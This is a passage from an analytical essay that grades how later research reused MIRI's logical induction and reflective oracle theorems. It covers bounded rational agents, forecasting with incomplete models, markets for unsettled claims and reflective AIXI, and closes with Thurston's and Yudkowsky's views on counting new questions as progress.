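The size of the allowance also depends on the trader's place in the list. With a $1 budget, trader number k can double its money up to k + 2 times, so trader number 8 gets 10 doublings and trader number 1,000,000 gets 1,000,002. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order of the list open, so a simple and useful trader could come very late. Kosoy suggested giving each trader a weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of its program. If programs are listed from shortest to longest but keep the original weights, a 20-bit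 program comes after about a million others and gets about a million doublings, compared with roughly 20 under Kosoy's weights.

Rob had said that results like this, for a particular good ordering, would interest him because they would bear on whether such methods could work in practice. But the mistake bound comes from the algorithm and its weights. The criterion alone implies no such bound, since a market that sets absurd prices for its first trillion days and then follows the algorithm is still a logical inductor. This supports Rob's narrower claim that the criterion is too weak to pick out good algorithms. Kosoy agreed that the criterion was too weak by itself, but valued it as a difficult first step towards stronger properties, of which the mistake bound is an example.

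Much of their disagreement comes from applying different tests. Kosoy asked whether the theorem shows that something is possible, which is enough for deconfusion, while Rob asked whether it tells anyone which algorithms to build, as precise specification requires. The mistake bound helps with Rob's question only if someone can find an ordering that puts useful traders early and a way to compute the prices fast enough. The participant who had defended the lack of uniformity doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because the fixed point that sets each day's prices is so hard to find.

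## Tracing who reused logical induction and for what

The forum thread did not settle whether logical induction was a first step towards anything. Later research offers some evidence, because people who need a theorem for their own work will use it whatever they think of the original argument for it.

A citation count measures this badly. It gives equal weight to a paper that spends one sentence on logical induction and a paper whose proofs depend on it. It can also miss papers, because some later authors cite only the shorter version that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2017. It is more informative to read what each later work does with the theorem and give it a grade:

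- **Passing citation.** The later work mentions or explains the theorem but does nothing further with it.
- **Borrowed idea.** The later work takes over a definition, a style of criterion or part of a construction, and proves its own results about something else.
- **Extension.** The later work adapts the construction to prove the same kind of theorem in a wider or different setting.
- **Essential use.** The later result would fail or need a different proof without the earlier theorem.

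A reviewer can assign a grade by tracing the proofs of the later work's main results and checking whether any would fail if the earlier theorem were false. The use is essential only if one would. The lower grades can still understate a theorem's influence, since researchers may find it easier to rebuild a good proof technique for their own setting than to use the original theorem as a step.

A later paper shouldn't count as reusing logical induction just because its ideas are similar. The idea of testing a forecaster by betting against it is older than logical induction, and a later author could have learned it from defensive forecasting. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) compares logical induction with this method, which chooses forecasts so that no continuous betting strategy can accumulate unlimited capital.

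It also matters who reused the theorem. "Logical Induction" has five authors, all of whom worked at MIRI. If they or their colleagues build on the theorem, MIRI is continuing its own programme, which it might have done even if the theorem was of little use to anyone else. Outsiders have less reason to persist with a tool that doesn't help them. A record of reuse should therefore note shared authors and employers, though neither counts against the quality of the later work.

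### Bounded rational inductive agents

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) argues against one obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor, which is to have an agent take the action with the highest expected utility under the inductor's probabilities. The paper says this fails because of the difficulty of evaluating actions the agent will not take, as Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017.

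Their alternative is the boundedly rational inductive agent. In each round, it picks one option from a finite list, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never defines the rewards the other options would have given, so the agent doesn't need beliefs about those rewards. It aims only for the current round's reward and ignores any effect on later rounds.

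The agent must meet two requirements. One is **no overestimation**. Over T rounds, take the average of

estimate − reward.

As T grows, this average must not stay above zero by any fixed amount. The requirement is very weak on its own, because an agent that always makes a terrible choice can satisfy it by giving low estimates.

The other requirement, **coverage of hypotheses**, prevents this. A hypothesis here is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It may do this finitely many times without giving a reason. To keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, it must have tested it by taking the recommended option in some rounds. The hypothesis's record is the sum of

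reward − promise

over those test rounds. Along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit. In other words, the agent may ignore an attractive promise forever only if it keeps checking and the hypothesis keeps falling short.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the digits of pi to show how the requirements work together. In round t, the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, or a sure payment x that varies by round. If the agent cannot predict such distant digits better than chance, it should take the digit when x is below one half and the sure payment when x is above one half.

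Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least x from some round on.

Suppose another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the test rounds are unrelated to the digits, the digit yields 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore eventually also estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least the larger of 1/2 and x.

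Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent must average 0.65. Always taking the sure payment earns only 0.55, and always taking the digit earns 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can reach 0.65 only by making the right choice in nearly every round.

The theory also handles a decision problem similar to the liar paradox. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and then want to make the other one. A boundedly rational inductive agent must cover the hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5, so it must average a reward of at least 0.5. The second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the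 first option almost always.

### Whether these agents depend on logical induction

Whether this use is essential depends on how Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist. Their proof uses an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. The winning bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round.

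The proof is mostly bookkeeping. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have too little money to bid its full promise, so its account holds less than 1. But its allowances add up to infinity, so if the agent rejects it in infinitely many rounds, its losses in tests must have grown without limit, and its record must have fallen without limit too. The agent also doesn't overestimate on average in the long run, because the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances, and the allowances shrink quickly enough that their average per round goes to zero.

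In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances over the first million rounds total less than 24, so the agent's average overestimate is below 0.000024. That is a good finite guarantee, but the same allowances make the agent slow to notice a hypothesis late in the list. Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends an option and correctly estimates its reward as 0.5, hypothesis 100 does the same for an option worth 0.6, and no other hypothesis recommends the better option. Hypothesis 100 needs more than 0.5 in its account to win an auction, and its allowances take about 10^2171 rounds to add up to that. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also meet the conditions and would cut the wait to about six million rounds, but they would raise the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds to about 3,300. As with logical induction, the long-run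 criterion doesn't favor either version.

The proof doesn't use the logical induction theorem, logical sentences, or a deductive process. It also doesn't need Brouwer's fixed point theorem, because bids in the auction don't depend on a price that hasn't been found yet. This also greatly reduces the computation the agent needs. If the hypotheses run in time of order g(t), the agent's running time is g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

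Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe their work as "in part inspired by" logical induction, and they follow it in judging a reasoner against all efficiently computable rivals. They conjecture that logical inductors with some added randomness could be used to construct their agents. Proving this would put the logical induction theorem to use, though the auction would still supply a proof without it. They also ask whether a modified criterion could imply the coherence properties of logical induction, which theirs lacks. Their work therefore borrows an idea from logical induction but does not depend on its theorem. Demski was at MIRI but had not co-written the logical induction paper, while Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University.

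"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" applies the idea behind logical induction to a question that logical induction had left open, how a reasoner with limited computing power should choose. The paper also applies its theory to games. Two agents that are rational in the paper's sense can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where some standard learning methods always end in defection. But the theory allows many other outcomes, so it doesn't predict cooperation.

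### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) stayed closer to the original construction. An incomplete model describes some features of the world and leaves others open. Suppose that in a stream of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no known rule. A standard Bayesian forecaster uses hypotheses that assign a probability to every bit, so it can't directly consider the rule about even bits alone. Kosoy represents the rule as the set of all probability distributions that agree with it.

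Gamblers take the place of traders, and each incomplete model comes with gamblers whose bets are guaranteed to be profitable if the model is true of the environment. If the forecaster kept assigning 60% probability to "this even bit repeats the last one" and the rule always held, a gambler could buy that bet at 60 cents every time and gain 40 cents. A forecaster that allows no gambler unlimited profit must therefore eventually predict in line with the rule. Kosoy's main theorem is that, for a countable list of incomplete models that meet certain conditions, one forecaster converges to every true model on the list.

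Kosoy treats logical induction as a case of a broader method she calls dominant forecasting, and is more interested in using it for prediction than for logic. Her theorem carries the original result over from logical sentences to streams of observations, so it counts as an extension. She constructs a new forecaster and proves its convergence, so it isn't essential use. She lists a MIRI email address on the paper, so this is also reuse by a colleague.

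Nine years later, Kusum proved a related result for a narrower kind of incomplete model, which sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the next bit. Kusum also limited the forecaster's total expected squared error by the length of a program that describes the bounds. Kosoy had guessed that a similar cumulative limit would hold for her own forecaster, but this remains open because Kusum's proof covers a different forecaster, built using reflective oracles.

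Kusum borrows little directly from logical induction. What it borrows concerns calibration, the property that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. To check forecasts in a range such as 60% to 70%, Kusum uses a definition from Garrabrant and colleagues that gives forecasts near the edges less weight, instead of counting every forecast in the range equally. With a margin of one percentage point, a forecast of 60.5% gets half weight. This avoids the kind of sudden jump that the continuity rule for traders also excludes.

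One calibration theorem in the original paper guarantees only that a logical inductor's average error keeps coming back towards zero, and another guarantees convergence under a condition on how soon the answers arrive. Kusum's forecaster sees each bit before predicting the next, and its average error converges to zero on every sequence, provided that enough forecasts fall in the range. Kusum's result would still hold if the logical induction theorem were false, so its grade is "borrowed idea". Kusum did the work on a PIBBSS research fellowship with two mentors from AIXI Labs, and it shares no author with the original paper.

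### Markets for claims that nobody can settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), computer scientists at the University of Warwick, study logical induction closely in order to develop a competing approach. They want prediction markets for claims that may never have a settlement date. "Bob will die" can be verified if it is true, because someone will eventually observe his death, and the same observation would refute "Bob is immortal". A claim of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, some condition holds" is harder to settle. Refuting it requires rejecting infinitely many candidates for x, and confirming even one candidate requires checking infinitely many values of y.

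Settling the bet on larger and larger finite ranges doesn't help. The claim "some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is false, but it is true among the numbers from 0 to t, for every t, because t is the largest. A market that paid out on this basis would value the claim as if it were true.

Their solution turns the claim into a game, and the price of a ticket on the claim is what traders will pay to play. The holder of a ticket on "there is an x" may exchange it for a ticket on any finite list of candidates for x. For a claim about "every y", the opponent picks the finite list. The exchanges continue until a computation or an observation can settle the remaining statement. In the example, the holder might name every number up to 1,000, and the opponent would answer with 1,001 and win.

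Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call logical induction "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and restate its algorithm in full. They then give three reasons for wanting a different approach. Logical induction doesn't use the structure of statements about "some" and "every", so it gives little guidance on how the price of "there is an x with property P" should relate to prices for particular values of x. It also takes a formal theory such as arithmetic as given, without explaining why anyone should trust it. And it is difficult to extend beyond formal logic.

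They keep the market design. Their participants are also efficient programs, which join the market one at a time with a finite total endowment. This is again a borrowed idea, and none of them is among the original authors or at MIRI. Their detailed criticism suggests that outsiders felt they had to answer the theorem, which a friendly mention would not show.

In 2025 the same two researchers published *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the design it builds on, small programs inside the system bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, collects the reward and sells the right on. The paper generalises this to markets with many goods. Its discussion of related work cites logical induction, alongside boundedly rational inductive agents, as an example of how markets can model reasoners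 with limited computing power. This is a passing citation, because neither the algorithms nor the results depend on logical induction.

Oesterheld and colleagues trace the internal auction by which their 2023 agents learn to John Holland's "bucket brigade", a much older system in which rules bid to post messages, and to Eric Baum's later Hayek machine. Their auction resembles these systems more than it resembles the logical induction algorithm. What they reused from logical induction is mainly the criterion.

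### Related work that leaves the theorem out

A search by subject can turn up papers that appear to reuse logical induction but don't. For example, *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) proves that for every computable trading program, there is a computable price sequence on which it never makes money. The proof constructs this sequence by running the program and moving the price against each position it takes. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each period. A program that buys one share loses 10 when the price falls to 90. If it then bets on a further fall by selling a borrowed share, it loses 9 when the price rises to 99.

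Svozil fixes the trader first and lets the market depend on it, whereas logical induction requires a single market to withstand all efficient traders. Svozil points out that no single price path can make every trader lose, because someone who always buys and someone who always sells short can't both lose on the same move. Logical induction avoids this obstacle because it allows traders limited gains. Svozil doesn't cite logical induction, so there is no reuse to grade. He cites reflective oracles once, as context.

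*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures how inconsistent a language model's answers are by the profit that a restricted class of traders could guarantee from them. Its definition of coherence comes from Bruno de Finetti's much older work on betting, so its resemblance to logical induction doesn't show that it built on logical induction.

A philosophy paper is more telling, because logical induction bears directly on its question. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) asks whether a computer could calculate probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, with every provable sentence getting probability 1 and the probabilities of incompatible sentences adding up in the usual way. The paper proves that no computable function meets both requirements.

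If such a function existed, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and keep either the sentence or its negation. We would choose whichever the function first shows to have a positive probability together with everything already kept. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that includes arithmetic and decides every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best available function is limit computable, and Mercier and colleagues think this is no use to finite beings, who can't tell how close an approximation has come. Alex made the same complaint about logical induction on the forum.

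They end by saying they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". Logical induction directly answers that question, because its daily prices are computable and only their limit has to be coherent. It wouldn't satisfy their demand for a known rate of convergence, but they would have good reason to discuss it. They don't cite it, so nearly ten years after the theorem, these specialists either did not know of it or did not think it relevant.

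*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to the field for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved. The citation is brief, but it could lead to further use.

A machine-checked proof would be stronger evidence of interest, because somebody would have had to work through every step. No one appears to have formalised logical induction in this way, although other MIRI research has been. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports that Berns used the proof checker Lean to formalise MIRI's "modal agents", which are programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other. The paper adds its own formalisation for agents with limited resources.

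### Which parts of logical induction people reused

| Work | Year | Grade of reuse | Overlap with the original authors or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 2017 | Extension | MIRI email address |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | 2023 | Borrowed idea | One of three authors at MIRI |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, on unsettled claims | 2024 | Borrowed idea | None |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, on reinforcement learning | 2025 | Passing citation | None |
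| Kusum | 2026 | Borrowed idea (a definition) | No shared author |
| Mercier and colleagues | 2026 | None | No shared author |
| Svozil | 2026 | None | None |

None of these works makes essential use of the theorem. The deepest reuse came within a year, from a researcher with a MIRI address, and the works by outsiders take less from it. An essential use may exist outside these seven papers, but the pattern within them is fairly consistent. People who wanted to make decisions, forecast observations or bet on unsettled claims took the idea of a market or a criterion that efficient programs cannot beat, then wrote new proofs, and had little use for the result about logical sentences itself. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that most of the benefit would come from the simple core of a solution, and it modestly supports the deconfusion argument. It gives less support to the hope that engineers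 would build on the theorem, because even the theorists who liked the idea found it easier to start again.

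## Tracing who reused reflective oracles and for what

Researchers who took up reflective oracles used the theorem itself, though most did so about ten years after it was published. Those who liked logical induction mostly borrowed its ideas and wrote new proofs.

Reflective oracles were reused quickly, at first largely by the people who had introduced them. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle to define reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that can consider worlds containing agents like itself. The 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem counts as an essential use, because its class of strategies would not exist without the oracle. But two of its three authors had also co-written the original paper, so it is weak evidence that anyone else wanted the tool.

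### Repairing the 2016 solution

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reported that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games and only suggested that its method also covered Kalai and Lehrer's players, who always choose the best action given their beliefs. It did not prove this or construct the class of strategies that a proof would need. Two of the four 2024 authors, Leike and Taylor, had also co-written the 2016 paper, so they were partly correcting their own work. The method was right, but an assessor who marked the problem as solved in 2016 would have done so before there was a proof.

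In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, each player holds separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy. Wyeth and colleagues model these beliefs as a weighted average of all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow, and they need a version of that average to be one of those strategies. This is difficult because the usual weights favour short programs, and a computer can only approximate them from below, with no known bound on the remaining error. The predicted probability of an opponent's next move is the probability of the history including that move divided by the probability of the history before it. If a program approximates both numbers from below, their ratio can drift up or down, so the program never has an estimate it can safely act on.

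Their answer is a program that reads its own source code. It approximates the numerator of the fraction from below, and for the denominator it queries the oracle for the probability that the program itself gives to the history so far. This avoids an infinite loop because the program never runs itself. The resulting strategy dominates the whole class, meaning that for every strategy in the class there is a positive constant c such that the new strategy gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that the other strategy does. This constant is the grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies in known repeated games.

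The new proof also had to be consistent with earlier impossibility results. Nachbar had shown that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions.
- Every player has a nearly best response within the class.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class only ever takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.

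The reflective-oracle class meets the first three and fails the last. It fails because of a contrary strategy that works through a numbered list of all programs. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle for what program t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in the round matching its number, it takes an action to which the contrary strategy gives probability zero.

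Foster and Young raised a different objection, using Matching Pennies. A rational player in that game tosses a coin only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. If someone adds a tiny random amount to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising and can't settle into the equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also create exact ties, because it determines how to count programs that run forever without an output. This correctly answers the impossibility theorem, but it makes the result look rather fragile as a description of real players.

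Much of the rest of the 2024 paper carefully extends earlier work. The original oracle handled programs that output 0 or 1, and the paper extends it to any finite set of outputs, with separate types for actions and observations. The theorem about Thompson sampling in unknown games comes from 2016 almost unchanged. The paper proves its own existence theorem for the larger output sets, so it doesn't rest entirely on the 2015 proof. It still counts as both an extension and an essential use, because the 2015 theorem is the two-output case, and the later results would fail if that case were false.

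### An agent that predicts its own policy

Wyeth and colleagues also applied the oracle to an agent that is uncertain about itself. AIXI chooses each action by searching through every possible plan. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead. For each action available now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then acted as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess player does something similar when they look one move ahead and judge each position by how they would probably play from there. The idea interests reinforcement learning researchers because searching through plans takes a lot of computation.

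Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would eventually perform as well as AIXI. Their argument assumed that the agent's real policy was among the policies it considered possible, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this was true. This is the grain of truth problem, except that the agent has to predict itself. The reflective-oracle class solves it in the same way. A program with the oracle can calculate the agent's beliefs about itself and find the best action according to those beliefs, so the resulting policy belongs to the class.

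The argument needed a second assumption, roughly that if the agent departed from its expected behaviour for one action, it would not end up much further from optimal play. Wyeth and colleagues called this condition "slightly unnatural" and left open whether it holds. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that it held for all reasonable hypothesis classes.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, refuted the conjecture with a counterexample involving agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and give more weight to simpler hypotheses. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and for some languages there is a computable environment where such an agent never approaches the best response to its own beliefs. The counterexample works with any oracle or none, so reflective oracles can't rescue the conjecture. Agents that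 plan further and further ahead as time passes avoid the problem. The oracle filled one of the two gaps in the original argument, but the argument does fail at the other.

### A second oracle

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has thirteen authors. Twelve list Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team as an affiliation, and the other is Hutter, of Google DeepMind. None wrote the 2015 or 2016 papers, and none lists MIRI as an affiliation.

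The goal was a theory of how several agents learn while learning about each other. Each agent uses a single model to predict both its own actions and its observations, so what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice can expect the copy to cooperate if it does, and therefore cooperates. For these agents to predict one another accurately, their hypotheses must include worlds that contain such agents, which requires another solution to the grain of truth problem.

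Reflective oracles could provide one, but Meulemans and colleagues disliked how they treat programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. When an agent averages over all programs, its predictions include these arbitrary amounts, which are unrelated to how simple the programs are. The same freedom in assigning probabilities helped Wyeth and colleagues answer Foster and Young.

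The team therefore designed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that can consult it, while the new oracle answers only whether one particular predictor, given a history, assigns the next bit a probability above p. That predictor averages over programs that can consult the oracle about the predictor itself. This makes the definition circular in much the same way as a reflective oracle's, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists. With this oracle, the missing 0.2 drops out of the average. Meulemans and colleagues also find it easier to relate to practical machine learning, where a system learns a prediction model and then consults it.

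The alternative has two drawbacks. All agents that use it must start from the same prior beliefs, because the oracle is built around one particular predictor. A program can also consult it only a limited number of times for each bit it outputs, so agents can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead, rather than optimally over an unlimited future.

For agents that plan without a limit or start from different priors, the paper returns to reflective oracles, in what it calls "minimal extensions" of the earlier results. A program with the oracle can run such an agent, so the worlds each agent considers include one containing several of them. Their predictions therefore become accurate on the path that events actually take, and each agent ends up responding almost optimally to its own beliefs. The conclusions in this half of the paper depend on the 2015 existence theorem, whereas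 the new oracle borrows an idea from earlier work.

This is the strongest evidence in the record that outside researchers needed reflective oracles. The team had a reason to replace the oracles and built a replacement, but still needed the original for results the replacement couldn't give. The team also concedes in the paper that the defect in the prior beliefs matters little for prediction in computable worlds, where the reflective-oracle predictor converges just as well.

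With either oracle, all the agents must still consult the same oracle, a limitation that dates from 2015. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as a kind of "precomputed consistency". Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They think it makes more sense when one agent uses the oracle to predict itself.

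### Learning half of a pattern

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AIXI could become part of its world without a reflective oracle. They compare ordinary AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. The most direct change is to have the agent use Solomonoff's method to predict its actions and observations together. People had generally assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

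They proved that the predictor can fail in a very simple world where the agent's reward always equals its last action, 0 or 1. With actions as the odd-numbered bits of a sequence and rewards as the even-numbered bits, every even bit repeats the one before it. A person would notice this quickly, but on at least one sequence of actions the predictor never fully learns the rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had found the underlying example in 2011 by using the predictor's own forecasts to choose odd bits that would mislead it.

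This is a worst case because an adversary picks the actions. The agent might never choose them itself, and Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that it would. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world.

Reflective AIXI avoids the difficulty, and they call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach. Their main reason is that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and so are the agent's choices, which is a better guarantee than anyone had shown for AIXI itself. One serious limitation they name is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. An agent that can already compute anything it needs has no obvious use for a faster version of itself. They cite reflective oracles only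 in passing, since their own theorems don't use them.

Kusum took up the same repeated-bit example in 2026 and showed why a reflective predictor learns it. The predictor averages over all hypotheses that programs with the oracle can express, weighted by simplicity. The proof compares it with a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast on odd bits and assigns probability 1 to a repeat of the previous bit on even bits.

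A program needs the predictor's forecasts to express this hypothesis. In ordinary Solomonoff induction those forecasts are harder to compute than anything in the class of hypotheses, so the argument can't start. With a reflective oracle, a program can obtain them to any accuracy, and the hypothesis belongs to the class. If its shortest description is K bits long, the predictor gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The two agree on all the odd bits, and the hypothesis gives each even bit probability 1. So if we multiply together the probabilities that the predictor gave to the correct even bits,

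product of those probabilities ≥ 2⁻ᴷ.

An infinite product can stay above a positive number only if its factors approach 1, so the predictor learns the rule. This holds however the odd bits arise, even if an adversary picks them. If K is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times, and 90% or less at most 657 times.

Unlike the mistake bound for logical induction, this one counts every error, because in Kusum's setting the predictor receives each answer before making its next forecast. The bound also depends on the length of a description, much as Kosoy had wanted for traders. But it doesn't show when the errors will occur, and no ordinary computer can run the predictor.

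For exact rules like this one, the 2011 paper had already shown that the rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor succeeds. The reflective oracle adds more when the rule is partly random. For example, if each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability 70%, Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's forecast of a repeat approaches 70% with probability 1. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the rescaled predictor could do this, and that question remains open.

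A further theorem concerns how much information a predictor's forecasts contain. Kusum builds a version of the reflective predictor whose forecasts can be used to recover every hypothesis in its class. The construction stores the hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts for certain histories, writing a probability p as 1/3 + p/3, so multiplying the forecast by three and subtracting one gives p. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the new predictor gives it at least a third of the probability the old one did.

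These proofs need both the 2015 existence theorem, which they use directly, and the dominant strategy that Wyeth and colleagues constructed, which provides their predictor.

### The same theorem in 2018, 2022 and 2026

| Work | Year | Grade of reuse | Overlap with the original authors or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | 2016 | Essential use | Two of the three original authors |
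| Wyeth and colleagues | 2024 | Essential use, extension | Two authors of the 2016 paper, neither listing MIRI |
| Wyeth and Hutter | 2025 | Passing citation | None |
| Meulemans and colleagues, with reflective oracles | 2025 | Essential use | None |
| Meulemans and colleagues, with their own oracle | 2025 | Borrowed idea | None |
| Kusum | 2026 | Essential use | None, but Wyeth was a mentor |

Reflective oracles have several essential uses, while logical induction apparently has none. One likely reason is that a reflective oracle is easy to use without working through the proof that it exists. A researcher can assume that one exists, give programs access to it, and start proving things about agents.

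An assessor in 2018 would have seen an essential use of reflective oracles within about a year of the original paper, and a solution to a problem open since 1993. The people involved were mostly the original authors, but "promising" would have been a fair verdict because the work was still recent.

An assessor in 2022 would have found much the same record. The histories in the later papers mention no theorem proved with reflective oracles between 2016 and 2024, though a smaller use may have gone unmentioned. The assessor could reasonably have concluded that MIRI had solved a neat problem in game theory and that nobody needed the solution for anything else. In both years the assessor would probably also have credited the 2016 paper with a complete answer to Kalai and Lehrer, which it did not contain.

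In late 2026 the same assessor would find three more papers with essential uses, one of them from a large team at Google. The assessor would conclude that reflective oracles have become a working tool in the theory of idealised agents, even though the theorem has not changed since 2015.

The recent papers are less independent than they appear in the table. Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, co-wrote two of them and mentored the work on a third, and the Google team thanks him in the fourth. Hutter co-wrote three. Wyeth's two papers acknowledge a September 2023 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker. The revival may have depended on one researcher finding the old papers worth finishing and one funder agreeing. If so, the lack of follow-up work in 2022 reflected how few people were working on such questions at least as much as the theorem's value.

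How much several years without reuse should count against a theorem depends heavily on how quickly the assessor expected reuse to come, and nobody has measured that rate for this kind of research. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that outsiders will ever need a theorem, and thinks that if they do, the first use has a 10% chance of arriving each year. After six years without reuse, the probability that anyone will ever need it falls only to about 35%. If the assessor had expected a 30% chance each year, it would fall to about 11%. The reflective oracle record favours slower rates, but it is a single case, and anyone can defend an unused theorem by saying that it has not been needed yet.

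It would help to write down in advance who should find the theorem useful, and then check whether those people are still working on problems where it could apply. For reflective oracles, the obvious candidates were AIXI researchers, and they were the ones who eventually used them. A long delay still matters in AI safety, even when the reuse is genuine. Game theorists could wait decades for an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's question without much harm, but a theorem meant to help make advanced AI safe is worth much less if people learn to use it only after those systems exist.

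## Finding questions that the theorem made possible

A theorem can also help by letting people ask questions they could not have asked before. This can happen without anyone using its proof, so a search for reuse may miss it. The geometer William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) gives a well-known argument for counting this as progress. Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that a tally of theorems doesn't measure this. He complained that the usual picture of the subject, in which mathematicians start from definitions and prove theorems about them, "doesn't explain the source of the questions".

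Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field because he was "cleaning it out", although plenty of approachable questions remained. He partly blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from. He had also assumed that people only wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject and prove things themselves. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and readers ran seminars on them. So if few new questions follow a theorem, the reason may be how it was explained rather than the mathematics.

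Thurston's view is influential but not universal. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) opens with Thurston's words and treats understanding as the ultimate aim of mathematics. *As Thurston Says* contrasts Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers and describe a very different practice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar standard to AI safety in the 2016 email that Soares published with his comments on the reviews. His example was Stuart Armstrong's work on the off switch. Armstrong went beyond the easy joke that holding an AI system's off switch might be dangerous and proposed "utility indifference", a way to design the system so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because people who had seen it knew there was a definite problem to solve. He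 wanted problems posed "crisply enough so that people can see they are open", and expected the useful core of a solution to take about three paragraphs to explain.

This standard is easy to meet on paper, because every new definition raises questions about itself. A new question is better evidence of progress if it passes three tests:

- Nobody could have stated it precisely before the theorem.
- Someone other than the theorem's authors worked on it.
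- People have answered it, or at least some questions like it.

These tests exclude most of what authors list as limitations. For example, the logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, but people already wanted a fast method before the theorem. A limitation like this becomes a new question only if the theorem supplies the terms needed to state it precisely.

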